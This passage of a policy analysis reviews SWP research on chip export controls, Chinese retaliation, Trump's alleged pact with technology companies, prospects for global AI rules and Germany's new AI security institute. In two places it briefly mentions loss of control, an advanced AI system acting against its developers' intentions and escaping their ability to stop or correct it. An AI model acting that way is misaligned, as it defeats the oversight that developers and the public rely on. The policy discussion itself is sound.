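The EU has moved furthest on investment. Its screening of foreign takeovers has grown from voluntary cooperation into a mandatory system covering almost all member states, as Peter-Tobias Stoll and Dorothée Falkenberg explain in the volume by Hilpert and colleagues. The EU also adopted an economic security strategy in 2023. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument lets it respond to economic pressure with trade restrictions, but it had not used this power by March 2026. These measures fit the 2023 advice, but they are weak evidence that the advice influenced the EU, because the Commission was already working on investment screening when the paper appeared.

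EU member states still decide on export licences. In 2024, von Daniels proposed an EU Economic Security Council to assess threats independently and speed up decisions. Two years later, Hilpert and colleagues still found the EU's decision-making structures inadequate. They advised Germany to coordinate its own policy through the National Security Council in the Chancellery.

Von Daniels also predicted that Donald Trump, if he returned to office, would demand that the EU impose broad controls on China but would exempt large American companies. The prediction about exemptions soon came true. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. It reversed the decision in July, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue. The pressure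 on Europe has come largely from Congress. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, Germany and four other countries backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

The 2023 paper is most clearly out of date on retaliation. Chorzempa and von Daniels observed that China had not substantially retaliated against American export controls, and warned only that it might punish smaller countries such as the Netherlands. In April 2025 China answered Trump's tariffs with worldwide export restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Germany gets 92 percent of its imported magnets from China, and many German companies had production delays. Because of this dependence, Berlin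 did not retaliate, according to OSW's *At the monopolist's mercy* (2025). China announced further restrictions on 9 October 2025, then suspended them under a deal between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

Tariffs set off this round, so it doesn't prove that European chip controls would have the same result. But it shows how much China could hurt Germany in response to such controls, and the 2023 recommendations don't address securing raw material supplies. SWP's researchers have since studied the subject. An SWP-Aktuell from December 2025 on American policy found that the main capacity shortage was in processing and refining.

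China is now extending its controls to AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also covers running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt. A European company could keep using a Chinese chatbot online, but might need Beijing's approval to install an unreleased model on its own servers. Europe, which in 2023 faced the question of whether to join American controls, now has to deal with Chinese ones as well.

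Chorzempa and von Daniels expected controls to leak in East and Southeast Asia without cooperation there, and later evidence supports that warning. In 2024 von Daniels cited reports that blacklisted Chinese institutions were getting access to advanced chips through hourly rental, American cloud services and smuggling via neighbouring countries. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nvidia and the US Justice Department are investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, though Huang said Nvidia had found no proof against it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

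Smuggling is also a sign that the controls hurt, since nobody takes that risk for something they can buy openly. How much they hurt depends on how many chips got through. McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the hearing did not answer that question.

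## What does SWP say about international AI governance and AI's threat to democracy?

American chip controls work, where they do, because China cannot easily replace a few American technologies. Europe depends on American technology much more broadly. Daniel Voelsen, who heads SWP's Global Issues division, argued in *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II* (2025) that this dependence had become a danger to Europe's economy and democracy. The paper appeared in April, three months into Donald Trump's second term, and advised Germany's incoming government. It covers technology policy as a whole, from satellites to social media, and forecasts that there will be no effective global rules for AI in the foreseeable future.

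### The bargain

Voelsen starts from the claim that Trump is trying to change the American separation of powers in his own favour by putting loyalists in charge of security agencies and pressuring the media and universities. Technology companies matter to this plan because they are powerful enough to resist it at home and are a large part of American power abroad.

Trump therefore offered them what Voelsen calls a pact. Company heads refrain from criticising him or his authoritarian aims, and in return he regulates the companies lightly and promotes their interests abroad. Joe Biden's administration had also wanted American companies to stay strong abroad, but it used antitrust law against their market power at home.

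Nobody signed such a pact, so the evidence for it is how each side behaved. Elon Musk used his money, reputation and platform X to support Trump's 2024 campaign, and was afterwards given wide freedom to reorganise the federal government. Cryptocurrency companies also helped fund the campaign. Trump had once dismissed cryptocurrency as a gimmick, but in March 2025 he announced a state reserve of it. Other companies moved closer to Trump after the election. Meta ended its independent fact-checking programme, and technology companies reportedly paid $1 million for a place in the small circle at the inauguration. The sum was trivial for them, but Voelsen thought it telling that they paid tribute so openly. Since then none of these executives had criticised Trump in public, even when his conflict with the courts drew a rare rebuke from the chief justice.

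Voelsen writes that Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice-President J. D. Vance share a "vulgar" libertarianism. They want freedom for entrepreneurs but have no interest in the rule of law, which the philosopher Robert Nozick thought freedom needed. In Voelsen's view, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had a more practical reason to keep quiet, since they faced possible antitrust measures. Voelsen expected Trump to keep using antitrust law as a threat.

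That last point makes it less clear that the silence is part of a bargain. Executives coerced into silence by fear of a government lawsuit may speak up when the threat fades or something else frightens them more, while those who stay silent in return for favours have less reason to. Three months of silence could have either cause, and the paper does not try to distinguish them.

### Why Voelsen expected no global rules

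If Trump gives technology companies as much freedom as possible at home, he is unlikely to accept international obligations that would limit that freedom, and no other country can force him to. Voelsen concluded that Washington would oppose any binding global rules for digital technology, and that this would especially hinder efforts to regulate AI.

UN member states had only just made a start in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on shared aims for governing digital technology. They reached consensus by leaving many details to later negotiations, but agreed to regulate important developments together within the UN. Those negotiations would now have to take place with the Trump administration.

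The Paris AI summit of February 2025 gave a first impression of how they might go. The American delegation refused to support even the non-binding closing declaration. Britain did not support it either, although it had initiated a similar declaration at the 2023 summit. Voelsen thinks this was probably a concession to Washington.

Voelsen concluded that Europe cannot build global digital governance without the United States, let alone against it, and that Germany and Europe should plan on having no effective global regulation, which makes regional and national rules more important.

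The paper is less pessimistic about ICANN, which manages the internet's global address book. Trump's first administration had considered taking back control of it. Voelsen wanted Germany to be ready for a conflict with Washington over ICANN, and expected it to find many allies. The reason seems to be that ICANN already exists and most countries have an interest in keeping it as it is, while global AI rules would still have to be created.

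### The advice to Germany's new government

Trump told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that he regarded European regulation of American companies as an additional tariff. Vance had asked during the campaign why the United States should protect Europeans through NATO if they regulated companies like X. Voelsen feared that Washington would demand that the EU repeal much of its digital law, or at least exempt American companies.

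If the EU gave in, American companies could entrench their dominance in Europe. The political damage might come sooner. Without regulation, online platforms would do even more to spread right-wing populist and authoritarian ideas and undermine the process by which voters form opinions. Washington might also push companies to weaken the encryption of users' data.

Keeping the rules would mean a long conflict, in which Trump could raise tariffs or reduce security cooperation. Voelsen thought Europe could endure this only if its governments agreed on why digital policy mattered, which they did not. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was considering Musk's Starlink satellites instead of the EU's own project. Governments also disagreed about encryption, and none had a clear position on X or the Chinese-owned TikTok.

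Voelsen therefore advised the new German government to use its weight in the EU to bring about a common position. If that failed, Germany would have to act alone:

- in the short to medium term, by making public administration, networks, digital identities and the platforms for public debate independent enough that Washington could not use them as leverage;
- in the long term, by using public funding, government contracts and private initiative to regain some technological independence over several decades, without aiming for self-sufficiency.

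The paper compares the effort to Germany's exit from nuclear power or Russian gas, and warns of domestic resistance and substantial extra costs. It is candid about the scale, but it doesn't estimate the costs or set an order of priority. The comparison with gas may be too optimistic, because Germany could buy gas from other sellers, whereas the leading AI companies are nearly all American or Chinese. In an earlier written statement to the Bundestag, Voelsen pointed out that European states have always tried to keep enough capabilities of their own in military technology. The 2025 paper asks Germany to do something similar for civilian technology.

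### Preparing for a conflict with Washington

By early 2026, SWP researchers were planning for the United States, Europe's old ally, as a possible opponent. *With, Without, Against Washington* (Lippert and Mair 2026), published in German in January and in English in March, collects fourteen contributions on what Europe can do with, without or against the United States. Voelsen and Alexandra Paulus, an SWP cybersecurity specialist, wrote the contribution on technology.

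According to Paulus (2025), in *Europas Cybersicherheit hängt an den USA*, Europe's cybersecurity depends on the United States because American companies dominate the world market for security software and threat information, and the US government helps pay for the databases that record software vulnerabilities.

Paulus and Voelsen imagined two ways Washington could exploit such dependence. In one, the EU refuses to send troops to secure a Ukraine deal made by Trump and Putin alone, and refuses to let Greenland be sold for a symbolic price. German authorities then lose access to their cloud-based office software, and carmakers' cloud services become unreliable. A social media campaign blames the German government. Washington says nothing in public, but threatens through diplomatic channels to go further.

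The chapter's other scenario, which it considers unlikely, is an open confrontation. American companies withhold software updates, and the US military's Cyber Command exploits the resulting security gaps to disrupt EU institutions. The chapter's main point about AI is that European companies also find their access to American cloud services restricted, above all for AI applications. A German company that runs its business on an American model could lose access to that model overnight for reasons unrelated to AI.

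To withstand this, Paulus and Voelsen argued that European governments should spend generously on cybersecurity at every level of administration and practise working without computers. They wanted the European Commission to watch the large American platforms closely, so that it could quickly punish violations or shut a platform out of the market. They also wanted ICANN's headquarters moved from California to a place outside American jurisdiction. A year earlier, Voelsen had suggested exploring cooperation with California to protect ICANN.

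Their proposals for putting pressure on Washington go much further than those in the 2025 paper. Europe could recruit skilled workers from the United States, tax digital services, cancel contracts with American technology companies, and restrict or ban American streaming services. It could also impose export controls on equipment that American chipmakers need. In an open confrontation, governments could nationalise American companies' European operations, such as data centres.

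Nationalisation would be of limited use for AI. A government that seizes a data centre gets the buildings and the chips, but not the next version of the model, and perhaps not a usable copy of the current one. Export controls are a more credible threat, because American chipmakers need ASML's machines. But Paulus and Voelsen expected any such step to worsen the conflict, so they wanted governments to prepare the measures well in advance.

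### AI as a tool of repression

*KI als Risiko für die Demokratie* (Voelsen and Schade 2026), a four-page SWP-Aktuell from October 2026, warns that AI could promote digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to watch, steer or repress a population. It focuses on AI, which the 2025 paper had treated as one of several industries whose leaders might side with Trump.

SWP's specialists had been following the subject for some time. The institute's reading list for March 2026, Schrolle's *SWP-WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik* (2026), includes an article on the strengths and limits of China's AI-based censorship. Another, by Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier, is about how personalised advertising can lead to state persecution. They see purpose limitation as a way to protect fundamental rights in the age of AI. Under this principle, data collected for one purpose may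 not be used for another.

Repression is a form of misuse, in which people in power use AI to do harm and the system works as they intend. Paulus and Voelsen describe a different problem, dependence on a system that a foreign government can switch off. Both differ from loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it.

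SWP's authors have written very little about loss of control. Voelsen does not mention it in his 2025 paper or in his chapter with Paulus. SWP's work on autonomous weapons is about human control, but of a weapon that a commander has decided to activate. Schrolle's list does include outside work on the subject, a report by the American research organisation RAND on a series of exercises about the "day after" artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work).

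### Has the bargain held?

By February 2026 Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its AI. Schrolle listed an article on the dispute, but SWP's January chapter does not cover it. Such a dispute should have stayed private if every large technology company had accepted Voelsen's pact.

The Anthropic dispute is only a partial counterexample, because it shows that the pact does not cover the whole industry but not that Meta or Amazon has left it. Voelsen's paper does not name Anthropic among the companies that came to terms with Trump. According to the paper, Trump supports companies only as long as they do not get in his way politically, so a company that refuses the terms can expect a conflict.

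The calls for regulation that autumn are harder to reconcile with the thesis. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. Trump adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules to suit themselves.

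Sacks may be right about the motive. But the 2025 paper described a government that gives companies the deregulation they want, and by late 2026 the government was resisting rules that at least one leading company was asking for. Musk, the paper's best example of a loyal ally, had supported a slowdown.

The political half of the pact has held up better. Companies can ask for an AI law without criticising how Trump treats courts, universities or the press. Paulus and Voelsen wanted Europe to hit American companies hard enough to make their pact with Trump less attractive. But blanket measures would also hit companies that want binding AI rules and could help Europe get them.

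### The case for negotiating anyway

Voelsen's forecast about Washington has been accurate so far. On 19 November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). Earlier that month, he had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). Washington's tone has softened since the spring of 2025, but it still opposes binding rules.

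Eleven days after Trump's remarks, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would try again, using its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, so Britain faces the obstacle that Voelsen described after the Paris summit. Trump might sign a general statement of principles, but judging by what he said in November, he would not accept much that binds American companies.

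That is a good reason not to rely on the compact but a weaker reason not to pursue it, because a government can write its national rules on the assumption that no treaty is coming and still send diplomats to negotiate one. Lippert and Mair expected no return to the old partnership with Washington, but they acknowledged that the next presidential election might bring some breathing space. If it does, countries that already have an agreed text will be able to move faster.

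Another option is to go ahead without the United States. Lippert and Mair recommended this for global governance if necessary, and named the UN, international law, trade, climate and energy. They did not list AI, and there is a good argument for leaving it out. A climate agreement without the United States still cuts the emissions of everyone who joins, but an AI agreement without it would not cover most of the companies building the most advanced systems.

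But some useful commitments do not need American consent. Governments could share reports of AI incidents, test models together, or agree to limit what their own police and intelligence services may do with AI. Such limits would be directly relevant to digital authoritarianism. The risk is that a weak agreement replaces a stronger one, as Dahlmann and Dickow feared a political declaration on autonomous weapons would.

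How much global rules matter depends largely on the danger. Europe can reduce its dependence by building its own infrastructure, and it can forbid its own authorities to misuse AI, but European law can do much less about a system that escapes its developers' control in California or Beijing. Voelsen's conclusion is reasonable for the problems the 2025 paper discusses. Anyone who takes loss of control seriously has a stronger reason to keep negotiating, even if agreement is unlikely.

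### Germany's AI security institute

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found a national institute for AI safety and security. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the institute will pool the government's capacity to analyse what modern AI models can do and what risks they pose, and will work with similar institutes abroad. The federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, had handled these tasks until then.

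The institute started work in Berlin at the end of August, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported. It examines, among other things, how reliably AI systems work and how to protect them against attacks and misuse. That month, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, described its scope as still unsettled and argued for setting it up as a GmbH, a limited company, for reasons of pay and flexibility.

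The institute could let Germany cooperate on AI risks without waiting for a treaty, since government testers can exchange results even when their diplomats disagree. It could also examine loss of control over AI, which SWP is not equipped to do.

Nothing so far connects the decision to SWP. Neither Voelsen's 2025 paper nor the chapter with Paulus asked for such an institute, and the decision was more likely based on existing foreign institutes. Testing American models would also do little about Voelsen and Paulus's main worry, which was losing access to those models, because a government can lose access even to a model it understands very well.
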